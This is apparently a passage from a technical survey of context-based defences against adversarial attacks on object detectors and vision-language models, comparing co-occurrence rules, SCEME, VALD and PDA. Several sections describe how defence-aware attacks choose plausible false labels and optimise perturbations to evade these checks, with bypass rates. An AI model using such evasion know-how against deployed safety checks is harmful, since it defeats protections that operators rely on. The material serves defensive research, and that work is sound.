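The check also accepts a wrong label if it fits the other objects in the image. Gairola and colleagues note that people appear with almost everything in COCO, so in a picture of a person and one other object, co-occurrence gives little evidence of whether a label is wrong. The mistakes that matter most on a road, such as labelling a bus as a car, involve objects that appear in the same scenes. Attackers can also choose such labels deliberately.

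A combination can pass a test of its pairs without appearing in any training image. In the example, a person, a crosswalk and water pass at a threshold of zero even if none of the four images with a crosswalk and water contains a person. Cai and colleagues mistakenly infer from the permitted pairs that the whole combination appears in the training data. Aich and colleagues considered a table of triples for choosing GAMA's sentences but thought it too tedious to compute. With 80 categories there are 82,160 distinct triples, which is not many for a computer. The greater difficulty for a defence is that many reasonable triples would appear in no training image, so the check would raise more false alarms.

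Finally, the rule does not use an object's position or size. A boat in an image that also contains water passes even if the boat is in the sky. Checks that learn richer context from the image can use both.

### GAMA's context score

Aich and colleagues tested their generator attacks against a check that uses the yes-or-no matrix. They define a detected attack as a misclassified image whose reported labels include a pair that is absent from the matrix. The number they report, however, is not the share of such images. They collect the labels that the victim model reports for all the perturbed test images and build a second matrix from them. The precision $p$ is the share of pairs in this second matrix that the original matrix also contains. The context score is the harmonic mean of $p$ and the misclassification rate $m$:

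$$C = \frac{2pm}{p + m}$$

If an attack causes a misclassification rate of 0.8 and 90 per cent of the resulting pairs are permitted, the score is $1.44 / 1.7$, or about 0.85. The harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so an attack with the same precision but a misclassification rate of 0.1 would score 0.18.

GAMA has the highest context score of the five generator attacks on both VOC and COCO. The comparison averages over three surrogate models and covers only the white-box setting. In that setting, GAMA lowers the multi-label classifiers' average Hamming scores to 23.8 per cent on VOC and 11.8 per cent on COCO. If the misclassification rate is one minus the Hamming score, it averages 0.76 on VOC and 0.88 on COCO. The context score could then be at most 0.87 on VOC and 0.94 on COCO, even if every reported pair were permitted.

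Aich and colleagues conclude that GAMA is the best undetected attack. The score does not establish this, because an attack can get the highest score by causing more errors, even if its labels are no more plausible. An attack with a misclassification rate of 0.9 and a precision of 0.7 scores 0.79. An attack with a rate of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 scores 0.72, although a larger share of its pairs would pass the check.

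The context score also counts distinct pairs, whereas an operator needs to know how many images the check would flag. Suppose the victim's detections contain 20 distinct pairs over 1,000 attacked images and the matrix permits 18 of them, giving a precision of 0.9. If each of the two forbidden pairs occurs in one image, the check flags at most two images. If they are spread over 600 images, it flags 600, but the context score is the same.

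Images that the victim still classifies correctly distort the precision by adding permitted pairs, which makes the attack look harder to detect even though it failed on them. Images that the attack reduces to one label do not affect the precision because they add no pairs, even though the check can never flag them. The score also includes no clean images, so it gives no false alarm rate.

### How many attacked images pass

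Cai and colleagues counted images, using 500 photographs from each dataset. Each photograph had two to six objects, so the check had more objects to compare than in a typical VOC image. In one experiment, the attacker had a copy of the victim detector but ignored context and chose the new labels at random. An attempt succeeded only if the detector gave the chosen object the intended wrong label and the full list of labels passed the check.

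| Perturbation budget | Success on VOC (%) | Success on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 35.2 | 52.2 |
| 30 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 34.0 | 55.2 |

These are shares of all attempts. Some attempts failed to fool the detector, so the bypass rate, which counts only attacks that fooled it, must be at least as high. At a budget of 10, the check therefore missed at least 30 per cent of the attacks that fooled the detector on VOC and at least 40 per cent on COCO, even though the attacker did not try to evade the check.

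It is surprising that more attacks pass on COCO, because a random label there is drawn from 80 categories and has more chances to clash. One possible explanation is the size of the training set. With a threshold of zero, each added training image can only add to the pairs the check allows, so a large set leads to a permissive table. The attack also gives objects that overlap the chosen one the same wrong label, which leaves fewer different labels to compare. Cai and colleagues do not test either explanation, and they do not report how many new clean photographs the check flags.

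### Honest scenes with unusual objects

Unusual scenes are hard to study because common datasets contain few of them, so Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made their own for *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*. They took 97,722 COCO photographs and used an image generator to replace one object in each with an object from a randomly chosen category. They then used three large vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to assess whether the new object's location, its size and the objects around it were reasonable. The models agreed on 73,929 images and classified 88 per cent of these as out of context. An object could fail on any of the three grounds, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the images a rule about label pairs would catch.

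Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller vision-language model on 2,000 unaltered COCO photographs and asked only whether the objects could appear together. They assumed that every object belonged in its photograph. The model was right 89.0 per cent of the time before they trained it further on their altered images, and 87.0 per cent afterwards. Used as a check, it would wrongly flag 11 to 13 per cent of unaltered photographs. A matrix built from COCO with a threshold of zero would probably flag far fewer COCO images, since most new images from the same source contain only object pairs already in the matrix, but it would also miss more attacks.

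The number of genuine photographs that break a co-occurrence rule depends heavily on how strict the rule is. For each COCO category, Gairola and colleagues ranked the categories that appear with it by NPMI, then compared photographs that pair it with categories from the top fifth and from the bottom fifth. Even the bottom-fifth pairs had appeared together in at least one training image, so a rule that forbids only pairs with no co-occurrences in training would pass them. A rule that forbade the bottom fifth would flag every photograph in that group, although all of them are genuine.

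The source of the table also matters. Gairola and colleagues trained versions of one detector on COCO and tested them on Objects365, another collection of photographs. When COCO's statistics defined which partners were unusual, the detectors scored 2.0 to 3.0 points lower on unusual scenes than on typical ones. With statistics from Objects365, the gap was 3.8 to 5.1 points. COCO's table is evidently a partly inaccurate guide to what is unusual in Objects365, so a check that relies on a public dataset's table may work poorly on images from an operator's own cameras.

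Unusual combinations of objects affect the victim model as well as the check. On COCO photographs, the models that Gairola and colleagues surveyed scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when objects appeared with unusual partners. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied the kinds of mistakes detectors make in such cases. They pasted single objects onto new backgrounds, some fitting and some not, and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, total detections fell by 31 to 44 per cent, and false detections also became rarer. The detectors mostly failed to report the objects rather than mislabelling them.

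Pasting can create artefacts, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on unaltered COCO photographs. They ranked the objects by how well they suited the type of scene, such as a kitchen or a beach, rather than how well they suited each other. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least suitable fifth and 8 to 23 per cent more in the most suitable fifth.

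If a detector misses an object in an untampered scene, the shorter list it reports is more likely to pass the check, so the detector's mistake can prevent a false alarm. The same kind of mistake would cause false alarms in a check that looked for absent objects to detect hiding attacks.

A better victim model can therefore make a co-occurrence check raise more false alarms. Gairola and colleagues generated realistic scenes in which no two of the objects had ever appeared together in COCO's training images, and asked people and classifiers to identify the main object. People identified it in 97.3 per cent of these scenes, compared with 98.3 per cent when it appeared alone. A classifier with standard training dropped from 98.0 per cent on objects alone to 67.0 per cent on the scenes. Training the same model on pictures with objects pasted into unusual combinations raised its accuracy on the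 scenes to 97.0 per cent. A check that uses COCO's counts would flag every such scene where the classifier correctly reports two or more objects. An operator who retrains the victim model in this way would need to measure the false alarm rate again, even if the table and the threshold stay the same.

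## Checking context with learned models

Li and colleagues designed SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl), a check that uses clean images to learn context that a table of label pairs leaves out, such as the objects' positions, sizes and surroundings. It attaches to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of the image that may contain an object and then classifies each region.

### How SCEME tests a region

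1. SCEME takes every region that Faster R-CNN proposes, along with the features that the detector computes for it. It adds one more region that covers the whole scene.
2. It links all the regions in a graph. Each region receives messages from the others, which adjust its features to take account of its surroundings.
3. For each region, it combines the original features with a record of how the messages changed them. This combination is the region's context profile.
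4. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. There is one auto-encoder for each category, and SCEME uses the one for the label that the detector gave the region.
5. If the rebuilt profile differs from the original by more than a threshold, SCEME flags the region.

The messages pass through gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that merge new information into stored information. In its standard form, a GRU combines a region's features $r$ with an incoming message $v$ as follows:

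$$\tilde r = \tanh\big(Wv + U(\gamma_r \odot r)\big), \qquad r' = \gamma_u \odot r + (1-\gamma_u) \odot \tilde r$$

$W$ and $U$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate $\gamma_r$ sets how much of the old features enters the proposed replacement $\tilde r$. The update gate $\gamma_u$ sets how much of the old features is kept. An entry of 0.9 in $\gamma_u$ makes the corresponding new value nine-tenths old and one-tenth replacement. Both gates depend on the region and the message, so their values reflect how the region relates to its surroundings.

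One GRU handles the messages from other regions, weighted by a learned score that depends on appearance, position and size. Another handles the message from the whole scene. Each has two gates, so the context profile consists of five lists of numbers:

$$x = [\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

Li and colleagues trained the GRUs to detect objects while keeping Faster R-CNN's weights frozen. During training they randomly removed part of each region's features, which forced the network to rely more on the surroundings. They then collected the profiles of clean regions, grouped them by predicted label and trained an auto-encoder on each group. An auto-encoder trained only on the profiles of speed-limit signs should be bad at reconstructing the profile of a stop sign at a crossing. The method needs no attacked images for training.

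### Four kinds of context and the hidden object

The messages between regions can convey four kinds of context:

- **Same object.** Faster R-CNN usually proposes several overlapping regions for one object, and their labels should agree.
- **Object and object.** Some objects tend to appear together, in typical positions and relative sizes.
- **Object and background.** A boat usually has regions of water around it.
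- **Object and scene.** An object should suit the image as a whole.

The training images do not specify which background regions go with which object, so the network has to learn which messages matter.

A pairwise label rule uses only the objects that the detector reports, so it cannot flag an object that an attack has hidden. SCEME also examines regions that the detector classifies as background, using an auto-encoder trained on clean background regions. If a perturbation makes the detector classify a stop sign as background, SCEME still passes the profile of the sign's region to this auto-encoder, which should reconstruct it poorly.

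SCEME relies on the detector to propose the hidden object's region. The detector failed to do so in fewer than 1 per cent of the hiding attacks, but Li and colleagues considered only attacks on the classification stage, because they knew of none on the proposal stage. An attack that suppressed the proposal would leave SCEME no region of the hidden object to test.

### Results by attack goal

The attacker in these experiments knew the detector's parameters and training data but did not optimise against SCEME. Each attack perturbed one object or one patch of background. The digital attacks used BIM, the iterative method described earlier, inside the object's box. The "physical" attacks used printable colours and smooth patterns to imitate stickers, but Li and colleagues added them to the image files without printing them. The results therefore do not cover changes in lighting, distance or viewing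 angle.

The experiments use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as their score. The ROC curve plots the share of attacked regions that a check flags against the share of clean regions it flags, as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region looks more suspicious to the check than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

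The table compares SCEME with a version whose auto-encoders use only the region features $r$, without the gates. It also includes feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs before and after simplifying the image. Li and colleagues adapted this method to individual regions.

| Attack | VOC: squeezing | VOC: features only | VOC: SCEME | COCO: squeezing | COCO: features only | COCO: SCEME |
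|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital miscategorisation | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Digital hiding | 0.620 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Digital appearing | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Physical miscategorisation | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Physical hiding | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Physical appearing | 0.653 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

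SCEME scores above 0.95 in nine of the twelve cases and does worst against digital appearing attacks. A fourth method, a probabilistic graph based on co-occurrence counts, scores only 0.675 on VOC and 0.605 on COCO against digital miscategorisation.

Most of SCEME's performance comes from the region features. Against digital hiding attacks, the gates add less than 0.01 on either dataset. SCEME therefore seems to find a hidden stop sign mainly because the region does not look like background, and much less because a crossing ought to have a stop sign. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations because, as Li and colleagues point out, the detector's deeper layers respond to a wide area around each region, so the region features already include some context.

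The gates matter more when the false positive rate must be low. Li and colleagues collected 1,000 attacked stop signs that Faster R-CNN misclassified and measured how many each method detected at a fixed false positive rate.

| False positive rate (%) | Squeezing: caught (%) | Features only: caught (%) | SCEME: caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 33 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 52 | 67 |
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 74 |
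| 5 | 3 | 83 | 89 |
| 10 | 8 | 91 | 93 |

These false positive rates are per region, but an operator is more likely to care about whole images. If each image had 100 clean regions and errors were independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent per region would mean that about 10 per cent of clean images were flagged, and a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 63 per cent. Errors on overlapping regions probably coincide, which would lower these figures, but the threshold still needs testing on whole images.

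### Where SCEME is strong and where it is weak

SCEME works on images with a single object, where a pairwise rule can't be applied. Against digital miscategorisation, its AUC for these images is 0.927 on VOC and 0.976 on COCO. The AUC falls to 0.889 and 0.891 with four objects, then rises to 0.912 and 0.965 with six. Li and colleagues suggest that objects in scenes with more objects are smaller and receive fewer regions, which weakens the same-object context. They suggest that relationships between objects eventually compensate for this.

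The results by number of regions fit this explanation. On VOC, the AUC rises from 0.830 when the detector proposes one to three regions for the attacked object to 0.950 when it proposes nine to twelve. On COCO, it rises from 0.896 to 0.988. Small and distant objects are therefore harder to protect.

An invented object is easiest to detect when it overlaps a real one, because regions in nearly the same place then have conflicting labels. The AUC for digital appearing attacks is 0.924 on VOC and 0.910 on COCO with substantial overlap, but 0.748 and 0.769 with none. An object invented on an empty patch of road would therefore be among the hardest to detect.

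Each auto-encoder needs many examples, so for COCO, Li and colleagues trained them only for background and 11 of the dataset's 80 categories (the ten with the most profiles, plus stop signs). They tested miscategorisation only towards the labels they had trained for.

SCEME relies on context, so its developers expected the method of generating a perturbation to matter little. Replacing BIM with the one-step FGSM changed the AUC from 0.938 to 0.947 on VOC and from 0.959 to 0.915 on COCO. The developers did not test perturbation generators such as TAP and BIA. These target the kind of internal features that SCEME uses as input, so SCEME's results against BIM may not apply to them.

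### Describing the scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internal features of one type of detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) removes this dependence with a check that uses only the detector's final labels and boxes. This paper is separate from *ADC*, though much the same group wrote both.

Their method divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turns each detected object into a "word" made of its category and the grid cell that contains its centre. The cells are numbered from 0 to 8, row by row from the top left, so a car in the middle of the bottom row becomes "7, car". The words, sorted by cell, form a sentence that describes the scene. VOC's 20 categories give a vocabulary of 180 words, and COCO's 80 give 720.

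A language model then checks the sentence. It uses the RoBERTa design with six layers. Like RoBERTa, it was trained to predict randomly hidden words from the rest of the sentence. Yin and colleagues made the training sentences from the datasets' correct labels, leaving out images with a single object.

To test a new image, the check hides each word in turn and records the confidence that the model assigns to the word the detector reported. The lowest value is the image's consistency score:

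$$c(T) = \min_i\ p\big(t_i \mid T \setminus t_i\big)$$

Here $T$ is the sentence and $t_i$ is its $i$-th word. A low score raises an alarm. Like the pairwise rule, this check decides by the least plausible match it finds. The pairwise rule tests one pair at a time, while the language model tests each object against all the others and takes rough positions into account. It still uses no pixels, so the attacked street and the genuine harbour in the previous section would receive the same score if their objects fell in the same grid cells.

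Yin and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLO, a detector that finds and classifies objects in a single pass. They used a perturbation budget of 10 and generated 10,000 attacks for each goal and dataset, except for hiding attacks on VOC, which has too few objects. The next table gives the AUC for whole images. For SCEME, they used the highest reconstruction error of any region in the image.

| Dataset and detector | Check | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
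|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Language model | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | Language model | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | Squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Language model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
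| COCO, YOLO | Language model | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, YOLO | Squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The language model performs almost equally well with either detector. It matches SCEME against appearing attacks and is only slightly worse against miscategorisation, but it is much worse against hiding. On COCO, its AUC of 0.55 for hiding attacks is close to chance. COCO images contain many objects, and the rest of the scene usually remains plausible when one disappears. Hiding an object can lower the score, which it can never do under the pairwise rule. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch without its wearer.

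Even rough object positions help detect attacks. When Yin and colleagues ignored the grid cells and compared only the categories, the AUC on VOC with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for miscategorisation, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding and from 0.88 to 0.84 for appearing attacks.

The check's mistakes resemble those of a pairwise rule. It missed a person relabelled as a horse next to another person, and a keyboard relabelled as a laptop next to a laptop. It wrongly flagged a genuine photograph of a person on a cow with a boat nearby. But it caught attacks that SCEME missed, such as a bird relabelled as a boat beside another bird. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders sometimes give too much weight to appearance.

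### Is the comparison with feature squeezing fair?

In both papers, the context checks usually beat feature squeezing by a wide margin. Feature squeezing was designed for images with one label, however, and the two adaptations to object detection may have weakened it.

Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on cropped objects and compared its predictions before and after squeezing. The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, so a perturbation might not transfer to the crop classifier. The classifier would then label the object correctly both times, and squeezing would not detect the attack. The stop-sign results are consistent with this problem. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, squeezing detected 8 per cent of the attacks, fewer than random flagging would.

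Yin and colleagues avoided the separate classifier by running the detector itself on the original and the squeezed image. They scored each image by its largest disagreement over all regions, and gave the maximum score of 1 whenever a label changed or an object found in the original disappeared after squeezing. A clean photograph with one borderline object can therefore get the same score as an attacked one. This may help explain the AUC of 0.52 to 0.53 on VOC with Faster R-CNN.

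Even so, squeezing beat the language model against hiding attacks in three of the four combinations of dataset and detector, most clearly on COCO with Faster R-CNN (0.74 against 0.55). Yin and colleagues acknowledge this exception only for COCO, but squeezing also had a slight lead on VOC with YOLO. Squeezing can find a hidden object if simplifying the image makes it reappear, even if the remaining objects don't look odd. An operator therefore has a reason to combine the two methods, although neither paper tested a combination. Both papers used colour reduction together with smoothing, so neither measured the effect of a median blur alone.

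### What the defender has to supply

| Requirement | SCEME | Language-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Clean images with labelled boxes, and many examples of each category | Lists of labels and positions, without the images |
| Access to the detector | Region proposals and internal features | Final labels and boxes |
| When the detector changes | Retrain the check | Keep the check if the categories stay the same |
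| Work for each image | Message passing and an auto-encoder test for hundreds of regions | One prediction for each detected object |

An operator without labelled data can run a detector on clean photographs and train the language model on its output. The model would then also learn the detector's habitual mistakes, which might reduce the false alarms they cause. SCEME's need for many examples in each category is harder to meet, so Yin and colleagues did not test it on COCO. They describe their own check as faster because it processes fewer items, but neither paper reports running times in seconds.

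### VALD: comparing answers across crops

Recent defences for vision-language models also test consistency, but most test whether the model's answer stays stable when the defender slightly changes the image. SCEME and the language-model check test whether the parts of one scene fit together. A genuine photograph of a boat beside a cow may therefore fail a context test but pass a stability test.

Kadvil and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, developed a transformation check for image captions. It needs no training and works in stages, so that most clean images avoid the expensive ones:

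1. The defender makes ten crops, each covering about 95 per cent of the image. The model's vision encoder turns the original and the crops into embeddings. If the crops' embeddings are on average similar enough to the original's, the model captions the original as usual.
2. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the original and for every crop. A small text model measures how similar the captions are to one another. If they agree closely enough, the system keeps the original caption.
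3. If they disagree, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, combines the captions. It keeps what most of them have in common and drops details that appear in only one or two.

In the second stage, each caption gets a profile $Q_i$ of its similarities to all the captions, scaled to add up to 1. The system flags the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeds a threshold for any pair of captions:

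$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

In one example, an attacked photograph of a snow-covered bench produced a caption about a coconut beauty product. The captions of the crops described a bench, trees and snow, and the final caption agreed with them.

Kadvil and Tal tested 1,000 COCO images with two attacks that use the vision encoder's parameters. MF-ii moves the image's features towards those of a picture the attacker chose, and MixAttack moves them towards a chosen text. The table shows how close the captions are in meaning to the dataset's human-written ones, where 1 is identical. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence, also compares captions of altered images.

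| Model and image | No defence | SmoothVLM | SmoothVLM with VALD's crops | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 0.722 | 0.715 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| LLaVA, MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.677 | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| LLaVA, MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.650 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| MiniGPT, clean | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| MiniGPT, MF-ii | 0.214 | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| MiniGPT, MixAttack | 0.297 | 0.657 | 0.683 | 0.711 |

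VALD recovers nearly all the lost caption quality, with no measurable loss on clean images. On LLaVA, most of its advantage over SmoothVLM comes from the crops, since SmoothVLM closes more than half the gap when it uses them too. On MiniGPT, VALD's captions for attacked images score slightly higher than ordinary captions for clean ones. Combining eleven captions probably improves the wording for clean and attacked images alike, so the scores do not measure only recovery from the attack.

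The detector flagged between 99.1 and 99.9 per cent of attacked images, so the paper's statement that it missed none is slightly wrong. It also flagged 3.5 per cent of clean images with LLaVA and 4.7 per cent with MiniGPT. Kadvil and Tal report a precision of 1, meaning that every alarm was genuine, but they calculated it on sets that contained only attacked images, so no other result was possible. If one image in 100 were attacked, a false alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would mean that only about 22 per cent of alarms were genuine. False alarms do little harm here, though, because a flagged image still receives a caption.

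The first stage takes 1.9 seconds per image, captioning the crops and comparing the results takes 18.2, and combining the captions takes 2.8. An attacked image that goes through all the stages therefore takes about 23 seconds, compared with 1.8 for an undefended caption and 52.7 for SmoothVLM. About 5 per cent of clean images go beyond the first stage, so the later stages add roughly one second to the average clean image.

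Kadvil and Tal did not test an attacker who optimises against the crops. The latent attack by Shaar and colleagues already averages over randomly cropped versions of the image while searching for a perturbation. A perturbation that has the same effect on every crop could produce stable embeddings and pass the first stage. Stable errors also occur without an attack of this kind. For one noisy image of two motorcycles, most of the crop captions and the final caption described three.

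### Stable responses and reworded questions

VALD is closer to the median-blur detector than to SCEME, because VALD and the median-blur detector both compare a model's responses to an image before and after a small change. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how strongly an image matched 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, scenes and other subjects, and how these matches changed after weak shifts, blurs or contrast adjustments. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, used these measurements to detect attacks on CLIP-style models.

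Stability under the image changes was the most useful addition. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it raised the share of detected attacks from 74.1 to 88.3 per cent, and all the features together detected 92.9 per cent. The AUC exceeded 0.95 in 41 of 45 standard tests. When the attacker optimised against the detector, the AUC averaged only 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of single-label pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test scenes with several labelled objects. Their detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, five times as long as a simple confidence check.

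A defence can also vary the question and leave the image alone. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to reword each question in five ways and split each version into three simpler questions. It combines the answers within each version and then takes a majority vote. With a budget of 2, it raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 44.5 to 75.4 per cent on questions about photographs, and from 24.8 to 57.0 per cent on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic test images.

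Part of the second gain may have little to do with attacks, because accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images also rose, from 62.5 to 75.8 per cent. Simple image processing achieved much of the same effect. JPEG compression alone gave 68 per cent accuracy on the photograph questions and 51 per cent on ImageNet-D under attack. Random changes to the image gave 70 and 55 per cent, and combining them with the reworded questions gave 80 and 67 per cent.

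PDA kept 70 to 74 per cent accuracy on the photograph questions and 53 to 55 per cent on ImageNet-D against attacks that averaged over the rewordings and simpler questions. The attack that averaged over both was weaker than the attack on rewordings alone, which suggests that the optimisation had not found the strongest perturbation. With a larger LLaVA model, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image and the fastest variant took 5.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence.

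An operator might instead ask a vision-language model whether the detected objects belong together. This would be a context check in the same sense as SCEME, but the model may be poorly suited to the task. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a test in which models had to recognise whether an object was present in a picture. They did well on objects that were present and on randomly chosen absent objects, but were less accurate on absent objects that often accompany the ones in the picture, because they relied on learned co-occurrence. A model with this tendency could confirm a false label that suits the scene, even when given a photograph that contradicts it.

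## Attacks that keep the scene plausible

A context check compares the victim model's labels, not the photograph itself, with normal scenes, so a false scene passes if it looks normal. In the example table of street and harbour labels, the true scene contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and its rarest pair has a count of 100. Cai and colleagues describe an attack that changes the crosswalk to a boat and the stop sign to water. The rarest pair is then the person and the boat, with a count of 120, so any threshold that accepts the true scene also accepts the false one.

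An attacker may not need to falsify a second object. Yin and colleagues concede that their language-model check cannot detect a bus relabelled as a car. They argue that such mistakes do less harm, because a self-driving car is unlikely to hit a bus that it takes for a car, whereas misreading a speed-limit sign as a stop sign in the middle of a road could be disastrous. That argument works for obstacles that require the same response, but not for a hidden pedestrian, because a street without one looks normal and the mistake could be fatal.

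Yin and colleagues tested only one attack method against this check. They reasoned that the check uses only labels and boxes, so it makes no difference how an attacker produces the perturbation. That is true for a given list of labels, but an attacker who knows about the check can aim for a different list.

### An informed attack on SCEME

In *ADC*, Yin and colleagues attacked SCEME, the learned check that rebuilds a context profile for each region. Their attacker knows every parameter of the detector and the check. The attack optimises each image separately, within a budget of 10, to make the detector give a chosen wrong answer without triggering the check. For comparison, they also ran a defence-unaware attack that targets only the detector.

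The table gives the fooling and bypass rates in per cent. The "both" columns give the product of the two rates, which is the share of all attempts that fool the detector without raising an alarm.

| Dataset and goal | Unaware: fooling | Unaware: bypass | Unaware: both | Aware: fooling | Aware: bypass | Aware: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, label change | 97.0 | 19.9 | 19 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 80 |
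| VOC, hiding | 98.6 | 30.1 | 30 | 98.6 | 87.2 | 86 |
| VOC, appearing | 90.5 | 43.6 | 39 | 68.2 | 96.4 | 66 |
| COCO, label change | 93.1 | 11.9 | 11 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 73 |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3 | 11.2 | 11 | 90.8 | 75.5 | 69 |
| COCO, appearing | 78.1 | 19.4 | 15 | 66.4 | 86.1 | 57 |

For label changes on VOC, the bypass rate rises from 19.92 to 90.51 per cent, while the fooling rate falls from 97.02 to 88.63 per cent. The share of attacks that do both therefore rises from about 19 to 80 per cent. On COCO, the bypass rate rises from 11.89 to 83.67 per cent. Evading the check lowers the fooling rate most when the attacker invents objects, with a fall of 22 points on VOC.

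At the threshold in this test, SCEME flags 10 per cent of clean images. On VOC, it flags the informed label-change attacks at almost exactly the same rate. It flags images with invented objects less often than clean ones. On COCO, it keeps some ability to tell attacked images from clean ones, flagging 14 to 24 per cent of the informed attacks that fool the detector. Loosening the threshold to reduce false alarms would let even more attacks through.

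These results may understate what an informed attacker could do. SCEME's separate auto-encoders make the best perturbation hard to compute, and Yin and colleagues only approximated it.

Keeping the parameters secret offers little protection. In the grey-box test, the attacker trained a substitute detector and consistency check on different images from the same source. For label changes on VOC, the fooling rate was 88.05 per cent and the bypass rate 92.34 per cent, about the same as with full knowledge. The fooling rate fell more in three other cases, from 98.57 to 85.33 per cent for hiding on VOC, from 86.90 to 76.25 per cent for label changes on COCO, and from 66.36 to 60.51 per cent for appearing attacks on COCO. The bypass rates stayed within two points of the full-knowledge results in all six cases.

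This substitute had the same design and categories as the victim system, so the test does not show how well the attack would transfer to a different detector or a different kind of context check.

### What makes the attack harder

When the attacker does not know about the check, SCEME flags 80 per cent of the attacks that change a label on VOC and 88 per cent on COCO. This is useful protection against such attackers if the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

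Having more objects in a scene also helps the defender. On COCO, joint success tends to fall as the number of objects grows, although Yin and colleagues show this only in a chart, without stating the values. They suspect that more objects make it harder to change the target and keep everything else consistent with it. For example, if an attacker had to falsify every object, and each change worked 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, all the changes would succeed in 81 per cent of scenes with two objects but only 53 per cent of scenes with six.

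The attack can make the detector report objects that the attacker never specified but that fit the false label. In one example, an attack meant to make the detector report a car as a television also made it report part of the car park as a table, which suits a television. In another, the attack was meant to make it report a car as a bicycle, and it also reported a person on top. These extra objects give a defender more false detections to find, if some other source of information can show they are not there.

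Yin and colleagues also confined the perturbation to the box around the target object. This lowered the fooling rate for attacks that change an object's label from 88.6 to 66.7 per cent on VOC and from 86.9 to 67.2 per cent on COCO. The rate for attacks that invent an object fell from 68.2 to 34.5 per cent on VOC and from 66.4 to 43.1 per cent on COCO, while the rate for attacks that hide an object fell less.

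The attacks failed more often because the detector was harder to fool. The context check, SCEME, contributed little to this improvement, as its bypass rates changed by about two points or less on VOC and rose by three to five points on COCO.

The hiding results on COCO need some caution because the reported fooling rate is 90.82 per cent in all three cases: with full knowledge, with a substitute system and with the perturbation confined to one object. The results may really be identical, but the repeated figure could also be a copying error.

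### One attempt against an unseen detector

Cai and colleagues studied an attacker who knows less about the detector but has the victim's co-occurrence table. The attacker prepares a perturbation on Faster R-CNN and submits it once to a different detector, without seeing the victim's output. The victims were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, each followed by a pairwise co-occurrence check. As before, the attack succeeds only if the detector gives the intended wrong label and the list of detected labels passes the check.

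The next table compares three ways of choosing the false labels. The first gives the objects random labels, as in the earlier context-blind test. The second changes only the labels of the target and any objects that overlap it. The third chooses labels for the whole scene using the table of permitted label combinations. The results are percentages of all attempts. Those for unseen detectors are averages over the three victim detectors, calculated from the published results.

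| False labels | Budget | VOC, attacker holds victim | VOC, unseen victim | COCO, attacker holds victim | COCO, unseen victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 30.4 | 15.7 | 39.6 | 14.1 |
| Target only | 10 | 48.2 | 16.3 | 47.2 | 13.7 |
| Plausible scene | 10 | 70.6 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 19.4 |
| Random | 30 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 55.4 | 25.6 |
| Target only | 30 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 68.4 | 24.7 |
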